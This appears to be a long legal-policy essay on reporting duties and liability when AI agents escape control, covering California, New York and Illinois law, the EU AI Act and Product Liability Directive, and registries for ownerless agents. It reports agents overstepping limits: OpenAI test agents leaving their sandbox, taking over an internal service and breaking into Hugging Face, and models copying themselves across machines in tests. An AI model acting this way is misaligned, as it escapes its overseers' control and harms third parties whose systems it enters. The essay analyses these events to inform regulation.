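The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a developer expects the state to discover one in ten unreported escapes, a maximum fine of $1 million makes the expected fine for not reporting an escape at most $100,000. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million late in the legislative process. New York also lowered its maximum penalties. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

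### Models that have not been released

The main model in the July attack was one that OpenAI used only internally. The three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but they define deployment as making the model available to others, which does not include lending it to an outside tester. OpenAI could therefore run this research model for months without publishing anything about it.

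The laws do cover internal use in two other ways. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets round oversight (Illinois requires this only from 2028). It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois it needs the agency's agreement to change the schedule.

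A quarterly summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned the unauthorised internet access in May only if its writers had heard about it. The laws also don't say how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report its assessment results but faces no minimum standard for the assessments, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

These summaries are confidential. California's lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to publish the risk assessments for internal models. California and Illinois restrict access to officials with a specific need to know, and their lists of what officials may pass on include incident reports but not these summaries. New York lets its office share both the reports and the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing, since federal security officials would want to see early signs of dangerous behaviour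 in unreleased models. New York has the better rule, because a state emergency agency is unlikely to have many staff who can judge what such a summary means, and federal agencies can keep secrets too.

California and Illinois protect employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who happened to see an agent using the internet without permission might not qualify, although general whistleblower laws could still help. New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection.

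### Data-breach and cybersecurity rules

California's data-breach statute requires a business to notify residents when an intruder acquires certain kinds of unencrypted personal information that the business holds, such as a name with a Social Security number or a username with its password. The agents accessed little customer data at Hugging Face, so Hugging Face probably had few people to notify, if any. The statute did not require OpenAI to notify anyone, because OpenAI ran the agents but did not hold the data.

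The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its October 2025 deadline. The company that suffers an incident would have to report it. If the rule covered Hugging Face and OpenAI, Hugging Face might have to report a break-in like the one in July, and OpenAI might have to report the takeover of its own service. Neither report would necessarily reveal that an AI developer had lost control of its agents.

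### Proposals for a wider duty

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft or loss of control would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories in the current laws for more demanding disclosures.

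California considered something closer to this in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm by doing so. It did not require deception or injury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed SB 53, a narrower bill also by Wiener. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers the narrower approach a mistake. The episode supports his view, although OpenAI could also have disputed the increase in risk under SB 1047.

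The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that agencies would receive more reports than they could read. The number of reports would depend heavily on what counts as an incident. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and would have had to file 9.2 million reports if every transcript with signs of internet access counted, but four if only break-ins at other organisations did. Agencies could also manage reports of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California.

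A good trigger would therefore be a fact that engineers can establish quickly, such as an agent entering someone else's system without permission or taking administrator control of its developer's own systems. "Loss of control", which SB 53 uses without defining, would be a poor trigger. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the report by Stix and colleagues, distinguishes between minor deviations, events that threaten national security, and human extinction, and recommends different legal obligations for each. The July intrusion would probably be a deviation. A single definition broad enough to include it would also cover many trivial errors, so a law could require a brief report for deviations and a much fuller one for anything worse.

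Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first if a full report would distract staff from containing the incident, then providing the details afterwards or when officials ask for them. They would reserve rapid reporting for a small group of the most severe events and allow more time for many others, including ones like the Hugging Face breach.

That is too relaxed for an agent that has entered another organisation's network. Such an intrusion may look minor at first, and the victim needs to change its passwords immediately. The first notice could cover only what the agent reached and whether it has stopped. It should go to both the victim and the state within a day or so of discovery. The full report could follow a month later.

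Periodic reports would suit less urgent events. A developer might report each quarter how often its agents left their sandboxes without reaching anyone else. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports also remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them.

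Officials will also need to revise the rules as they learn which events matter, and New York has given its new office the power to do this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, lists the office's rulemaking authority and the 72-hour deadline among the RAISE Act's marked departures from SB 53. The office can consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident, which could fix the problem of brief reports without a new statute. It may not be able to require reports of escapes outside the four categories, because a court might say that the legislature had already decided which incidents count. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, since officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event.

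Filling in an incident report form costs little compared with training a frontier model, though developers may still object to the cost of complying. The larger expense is the monitoring needed to notice an escape, which a careful developer should pay for anyway. Companies that operate nationally would also prefer one form to three.

The risk that reports will expose secrets is more serious. A detailed report might describe an unfixed software flaw or how a developer trains its models, and government systems are not always secure. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any data. Keeping the most sensitive technical details out of the first notice would reduce the danger, and investigators could inspect them later at the developer's offices.

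### Amendments, enforcement and the threat of federal law

In August, OpenAI joined the calls for a stronger law by asking California to amend SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards".

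Governor Newsom ordered a review in September. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, mandatory outside testing, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

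*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. The first risk is a reason to let SB 53 produce some evidence first. The report describes the law as a first step and says that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state doesn't need to wait to do that, because a law that may not cover the best-known AI escape so far will produce little evidence about escapes.

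California appears not to have amended the reporting duty in SB 53, and no penalty under the law has become public. The New York and Illinois laws can't be enforced until January. California may have an easier case under a different part of SB 53, which penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta already alleges that OpenAI never set up monitoring that its Preparedness Framework required. To win a penalty on that ground, he would not have to show that a model deceived anyone or that the July intrusion was a critical safety incident.

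Federal law could displace all three statutes. IAPP reports that the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. SB 53 may be more vulnerable than the RAISE Act to the argument that a state is regulating conduct beyond its borders. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53, unlike the New York law, does not expressly limit its territorial reach. Congress is the greater threat because it could override the state reporting duties, with or without setting a weaker federal one.

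Each law lets a developer follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own if the state agrees that the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Even a federal guidance document can qualify, and a developer that chooses to follow it breaks state law if it fails to comply. If the White House accord's minimum standards for internal controls included strict enough incident reporting, the states could enforce that voluntary standard against any developer that chose to follow it, though Illinois would also require independent audits.

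## European Union rules on incident reporting and product liability

Two European Union laws could apply when an AI agent escapes. The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its fines are far larger than those in the American state laws. The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products and expressly treats software as a product. Neither law fits an internal test well, because the AI Act mostly regulates models that are on the market and the directive compensates only individuals.

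### The two reporting duties in the AI Act

The European Union defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

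This is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, because one serious injury qualifies and nobody has to show that a model deceived its developer.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

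Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants or controls a medical device. They must report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, normally within 15 days. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains this duty but does not cover Article 55.

Article 73 will have little effect for another year because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, though not Article 73 itself. The high-risk rules moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the amendments, reports also go to the AI Office if the same company built the high-risk system and the model inside it. An agent in a hacking test is unlikely to be a high-risk system in any case, so Article 55 matters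 more for escapes like the one in July.

### Deadlines and monitoring in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not define "undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines by type of incident.

| What the model led to | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
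|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days (2 if the infringement is widespread) |

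Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. The company must also report if it thinks a link is reasonably likely, even if it has no proof.

The five-day category includes the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights. The European Commission defines this as access to or transfer of a model's weights from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. A model that gets into the storage could therefore trigger a report even if it transfers no weights out. California requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. This condition suits theft poorly because the consequences may take months to appear.

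The Code treats a model that copies itself to outside systems as an insider threat. Signatories promise to keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, and to set up alerts for when weights are copied to devices they do not manage. Both are sensible precautions against an agent that copies itself to a rented server.

An initial report must give the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates the authorities at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards. The company must keep its records for at least five years. These reports are far more useful than the "short and plain statement" that California accepts. The Commission has published a standard form, according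 to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

The monitoring commitments are weaker for an escape during a test. After release, signatories monitor a model through, for example, user feedback, rewards for finding flaws and checks on its hidden reasoning. They also give some outside evaluators free access to the released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. During development, signatories must run brief evaluations at chosen points, and before release they must complete a full risk assessment with rigorous testing. But the Code does not require anyone to watch agents live during a hacking test, and OpenAI failed to do so from 8 to 13 July.

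Signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases to identify incidents. This commitment could have helped after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, because a company that took it seriously would have checked its own test logs.

The Code also requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this definition does not imply that the loss is irreversible. But loss of control is not reportable in itself. If a developer lost control of an agent for a week and the agent did no harm, the episode would count as a near miss under the Code. The developer might have to reassess its safety framework, but it would report the near miss to the AI Office only if it later had a related serious incident.

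The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the code of practice for general-purpose AI included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

Under the 2026 amendments, signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act, and the Commission can no longer approve such codes through a formal legal act. Meta still has to obey Article 55, though it can argue about what "undue delay" means. The AI Office will probably use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark, since at least eight major AI companies, including xAI, have accepted them.

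### Whether a model under test is on the market

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model. An agent escapes and spends two days on the servers of a software company in Germany, reading files and copying passwords. The company spends €2 million on new machines, credentials and forensic specialists, and loses €1 million in sales.

The developer's best argument is that the AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and this developer had tried to keep its agent inside a sandbox.

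Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, makes the answer less certain. It states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's application to internal models an open question. Apollo argues that the Act applies once a developer puts a system to use in the EU, even if only its own staff use it, or uses the system's output there. The Act does not cover testing before that point, or models developed and used solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would probably apply if the developer's engineers in Dublin already used the model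 to write code for the company's products, but it would not apply if the model had only ever taken tests in California.

That distinction has little to do with the danger to the German company. A model under test may even be more dangerous than one in everyday use, because testers often remove its filters.

The Code goes further than the Act because its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. A signatory has therefore arguably promised to report the German break-in even if the Act does not require it. But the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so the AI Office would struggle to fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the law.

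OpenAI would have had a weaker argument in July, because one of the models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling. The exclusion for testing before release does not cover tests of a released model. OpenAI had switched off the usual filters, but under the Code, versions with few or no safeguards count as part of the same model. OpenAI could still dispute how much Sol had contributed, because about 95% of the agents ran on the research model.

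The Commission could clarify much of this without new legislation by revising its July 2025 guidelines on which models the Act covers and when a company has placed one on the market. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A revised version could state that a model with systemic risk is covered as soon as its agents affect anyone outside the company. The EU's Court of Justice might disagree, but developers would at least know when the Commission expects a report.

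### When a report would be due

Even if the Act applies, the German break-in may not count as a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, and a software company is not usually critical infrastructure. The company replaced its machines, but mainly because it no longer trusted them, which may not amount to serious harm to property. The best argument that the break-in does count, under the Act's own definition, is that the agent read personal data. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the intrusion could infringe obligations that protect it. If the break-in counts, the developer would have 15 days to report it.

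The Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits better and gives the developer only five days to report. But this category does not appear in the Act's definition, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that it must report a break-in only if the break-in also caused one of the harms in the Act. This would defeat much of the deadline's purpose, because stealing a model's weights often causes none of those harms at first. The Code also calls for interpretation in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks. The better reading is that a signatory must report the break-in, but the Commission should confirm this.

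OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, ten days before California's. If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service also counted as a serious breach, the report on it would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had to describe its response in that report, so the AI Office might have learned that the tests had already resumed.

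The AI Office could not have acted on that report in time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. Like the American laws, the Code also does not require a developer to tell the victim, which is a serious fault. The AI Office would at least learn the victim's name from the report and could consider warning the victim.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Eduverse, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. If the Commission discovered only one in ten unreported incidents, the expected fine could reach €60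 million, compared with $100,000 under SB 53.

These powers are less useful during an escape. A market recall has no effect on a model that was never on the market. The Commission can require safeguards if its evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, but an evaluation is likely to take longer than the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers to investigate AI systems that a company builds on its own models, which would include most developers' own agents. Officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to preserve data, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it refuses to cooperate. American accident investigators have similar powers, which let them examine a plane crash without the airline's permission. But AI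 Office officials can enter only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. The powers also apply only if the Act covers the system, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers internal tests.

Incident reports made in the EU could also help authorities elsewhere. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may soon receive reports that matter to American security. With such an agreement, American officials could learn from Brussels of an escape before a developer's report to California was due. Governments should negotiate one before the next serious incident, because a five-day reporting deadline does little for authorities outside the EU if arranging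 access to the report then takes months.

The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a developer's engineers, but an American plaintiff could still try to use the facts in the report as evidence.

### How the Product Liability Directive works

The directive applies to products that enter the market or service from 9 December 2026. Its original text said "after 9 December", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start a day earlier. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985. But if a manufacturer substantially changes one through an update, the new rules can apply to the changed version.

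A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Four days before the deadline, it is unclear how many will be ready. Germany's government, for example, approved a draft law in December 2025, but parliament still had to pass it. If a country is late, its residents cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

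Suppose a woman in Spain buys an AI agent in 2027 to tidy the files on her home computer. The agent goes beyond its task, deletes her family photographs and leaves the computer unusable. She wants the developer to pay to repair the computer and recover the photographs.

She first has to show that the agent is a product. This is often disputed in the United States, but the directive covers software whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and expressly includes AI systems. The only major exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. The developer counts as the manufacturer. If the developer has no base in the EU, she can sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative there.

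Liability is strict, but the claimant must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A recital adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The developer therefore could not escape liability by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to delete the photographs.

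The evidence is mostly in the developer's logs. If the woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer refuses, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Deleting photographs during a tidy-up would probably count as an obvious malfunction.

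If a claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and proving them would otherwise be excessively difficult. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI agents, because developers often don't know why their agents misbehave.

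These rules are a big improvement for individuals, but a developer has to disclose only evidence that it has. If it deleted the agent's logs after 30 days and the woman complained after two months, it would have no logs to disclose, and the court might not treat that as a refusal. National lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to keep an agent's logs long enough to cover ordinary complaints.

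### Why a breached company cannot use the directive

The German software company could not recover its €3 million under the directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons (human beings), so a company, as a legal person, has no claim of its own.

The directive also does not cover the kind of loss the company suffered. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not create liability by themselves. A self-employed programmer could sue as an individual but still could not recover the cost of restoring her clients' files.

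A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An American developer that had only tested an unreleased model in the United States would have a strong defence. The defence would be less certain for a European developer that already used the model in its own business, because "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use in the EU.

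The market defence could leave even individuals without compensation. If the agent had deleted private photographs that the German company stored for its customers, the customers would have suffered a loss that the directive recognises, but their claim would still fail if the model had never been on the market. This is arbitrary from the customers' point of view, since they did not buy the agent and their loss is the same whether or not anyone else could.

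### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied when a person or company claimed that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. National law would still have determined what counted as fault and which losses a victim could recover, but the directive would have made two parts of the case easier to prove.

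A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. If a claimant proved fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

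There were good reasons to drop the proposal. The Product Liability Directive already makes it easier for individuals to prove their claims, and many companies complained about overlapping AI laws. National courts have applied fault law to new technologies for more than a century, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought English law could deal with AI too. The proposal was also complicated. A claimant would have had to prove fault before the presumption of causation applied, and fault is usually the hardest part to prove without a developer's internal records.

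Opponents say that withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive leaves victims with 27 different national systems. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the decision a strategic mistake and argued that legal uncertainty would benefit the largest technology companies. A small company whose servers an agent has entered may be unable to afford even one lawyer in its own country, while a large developer can afford lawyers in every country. The Product Liability Directive does not solve this problem, because companies cannot claim compensation under it.

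But the proposal would have done little for the German software company. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and an agent in a hacking test probably is not one. The presumption of causation would have helped little, because the company's main difficulties would be proving that the developer was careless and recovering a purely financial loss. The proposal left the rules on financial loss to national law.

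### What national law must now do

A European court would normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so the compensation a harmed company recovers could depend on where it is located.

German law protects listed interests, including life, health and property, but it does not generally compensate financial loss caused by carelessness. German courts have sometimes treated altered or deleted data as damage to the device that stores it. If the agent had changed the company's machines, the company might recover the cost of restoring them and the sales it lost in the meantime, but it might recover nothing if the agent had only read files and copied passwords.

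French law covers a wider range of losses. Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and it has no general exception for financial loss. A company in Lyon that suffered the same intrusion could claim the full €3 million, though it would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the intrusion caused each loss.

Evidence is hard to get in both countries. A French judge can order a party to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins, but German courts don't offer the broad exchange of documents found in American litigation. But a US statute lets federal courts order people and companies in their district to provide evidence for foreign proceedings. The German company could ask a court in California for the developer's logs and internal messages. The judge might refuse or narrow the request, but if the AI system escaped from an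 American laboratory, the statute could be more useful than the disclosure rule that the Commission withdrew.

The EU therefore needs to settle which losses count more than it needs to revive the whole AI Liability Directive. A short rule could let any person or company recover the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion by someone else's AI system if the developer or operator was at fault. It should cover internal tests as well as released products. The German company would then recover its €2 million in response costs, but perhaps not its lost sales. Excluding lost sales would keep the developer's liability within predictable limits.

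## AI agents with no traceable owner

A right to recover the cost of an intrusion is of little use if the victim cannot find the developer or operator. An agent might run on rented, stolen or donated computers after its operator has lost control of it, abandoned it or gone into hiding. A company it broke into might know a server address but would have nobody to sue. No court appears to have decided such a case. By contrast, each of the 2026 escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic had a possible defendant.

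### How well agents can survive on their own

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

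Those findings concern machines that a company can search and switch off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report for Anthropic that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed every step of copying themselves to new machines in simplified tests. Models with up to 30 billion weights managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Versions that spread across cheap household devices could follow soon afterwards. Their numbers might take days to double, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off.

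The website Live in the Future describes a similar result from May, when one of Anthropic's models copied itself in 81% of attempts in a test by the research group Palisade. Palisade had told the agents to copy themselves and had given them poorly secured target machines with suitable hardware.

Anthropic's tests were also easier than real life because the researchers removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026)). Critics add that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere (The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026)). This objection also matters for liability, because if the controlling model runs on a cloud account, someone can shut the account down and look up the customer.

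### Who could be sued

A known operator who has lost control of an agent is the easiest to sue. The victim can claim that the operator was negligent in letting the agent escape, or in failing to stop it or warn people. Britain's highest court considered a similar case involving people in 1970, after seven young offenders escaped from their guards on an island and damaged a yacht. It held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. One judge, Lord Diplock, limited the duty to nearby property that the offenders were likely to steal or damage while getting away. Distance is a poor limit for an agent that can reach any computer on the internet, but the time since the escape may matter. An operator will find it easier to disclaim responsibility for harm done six months after the escape than on the first day, especially if someone else has changed the agent since.

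Negligence is a better ground for liability here than agency law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that liability under agency law depends on how much control the principal exercises. An operator could therefore escape liability under agency law by not controlling its agent, but in negligence that failure can itself be the fault.

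If the operator was a company that has since closed, the victim has limited time to sue. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, people can generally sue a company for up to three years after it dissolves, and shareholders may have to return money they received when it closed.

An anonymous operator who sends out an agent to steal is harder to find than OpenAI but would be easier to convict, because the intent is obvious. American courts let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand customer records from hosts, payment companies and model providers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people for using stolen customer credentials to misuse its AI services. Two months later it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. But Microsoft has a department for such cases and held the records of the service the defendants had misused. A small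 company would have to pay lawyers to seek records from one host after another, and might reach one that accepts cryptocurrency and keeps no records.

A modified open-weight model may be easy to recognise, but thousands of people may have downloaded it, and the weights don't show who is running them. The best defendant is the person who removed the safeguards or ran the modified model. If nobody can find that person, the victim might sue the original developer for negligence. American courts often hold that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was similarly lenient towards developers about misuse. The claim would be stronger against a developer that had seen its model copy itself in tests and published the weights anyway. Even if the claim succeeded, the victim might not be able to collect any money. The company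 behind GLM-5.2, for example, is based in Beijing, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments.

If an agent copies itself without instructions, the victim can argue that a careful operator would have prevented the copying. The 2026 tests support this argument because they make copying foreseeable. But each generation of copies makes it harder to prove which original a copy came from, since copies of a model can be identical.

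*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility" for it. But in a footnote, Burgess says a human clone would not be the original person's responsibility. Applied to AI, that idea could excuse the original agent's owner from responsibility for its copies. Courts should not accept it, because a copied agent, unlike a human clone who could earn money, may have nothing with which to pay damages.

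The owners of the computers an agent runs on are also possible defendants. Someone who knowingly lends a computer to an ownerless agent in effect becomes its operator. A family whose television box an agent has hijacked is a victim, and would probably owe nothing unless it knew about the problem and ignored it. The manufacturer is a better defendant if it sold the box with an obvious security flaw. California has required reasonable security in connected devices since 2020, but only public authorities can enforce that law.

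### Registering agents and their copies

Several proposals would tie each agent to a person in advance. The simplest is an identifier, comparable to a business registration number, which shows that a particular agent took part in a transaction. This helps a victim only if the identifier leads to someone who can pay. Blycha and colleagues describe Kevin Werbach's scheme, which has three levels of registration. At the highest level, the operator posts a bond, which gives victims some money to claim. Blycha and colleagues also report that Singapore is considering a national registry and that a draft Vietnamese law would let officials link software to its owner.

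Their own scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is much more detailed. A company first enters its agent in an independent registry, naming a person or company that is accountable for it. One document, comparable to a birth certificate, records who created the agent and with what authority. Another sets out what the agent may do and when it must ask a human.

Software then checks each legally significant action against these documents before it happens, and can allow it, block it or refer it to someone. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a digital credential, which that organisation checks against the registry. Organisations can refuse agents that have no valid credential.

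Each copy needs its own entry from the moment it is created, linked to the agent that made it. The owner decides in advance how many copies the agent may make, where they may run and how much they may spend. No copy can have more authority than its parent, and cancelling the parent's authority also cancels that of every registered descendant. An agent without an owner cannot register. If an owner disappears, the agent loses its authority when its credential expires or it misses a compulsory check-in.

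Suppose a wholesaler in Sydney registers a purchasing agent, allows it two copies and issues credentials that last 24 hours. The agent makes a third, unauthorised copy.

| What the third copy does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tries to rent a server from a host that admits only registered agents | The host refuses |
| Presents its parent's credential as its own | It may get in until the host learns that the wholesaler has cancelled the credential, or until the credential expires |
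| Rents a server from a host that does not check | The host accepts it |
| Logs in with a human customer's stolen password | The host accepts it unless it can tell an agent from a person |
| Runs on hijacked television boxes and buys nothing | Nobody checks it |

Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA cannot stop a determined operator from staying outside the scheme or running an open-weight model on other hardware. They expect unregistered agents to find it harder to get computers, money and data as more organisations refuse to deal with them. Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts. This pressure only works on agents that have to trade for what they need rather than steal it. In one of the Anthropic tests they cite, which was deliberately made trivial to break into, an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials without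 buying anything.

The paper's comparison of registration to vehicle licensing is too generous, because police can see a car without number plates, while an unregistered agent can look like ordinary internet traffic. A law could make it an offence to run an unregistered agent, but prosecutors would still have to find the operator. Victims could find most of the operators who register even without the scheme. Its authors are running simulations to measure how much harm the scheme prevents, but have not yet published results.

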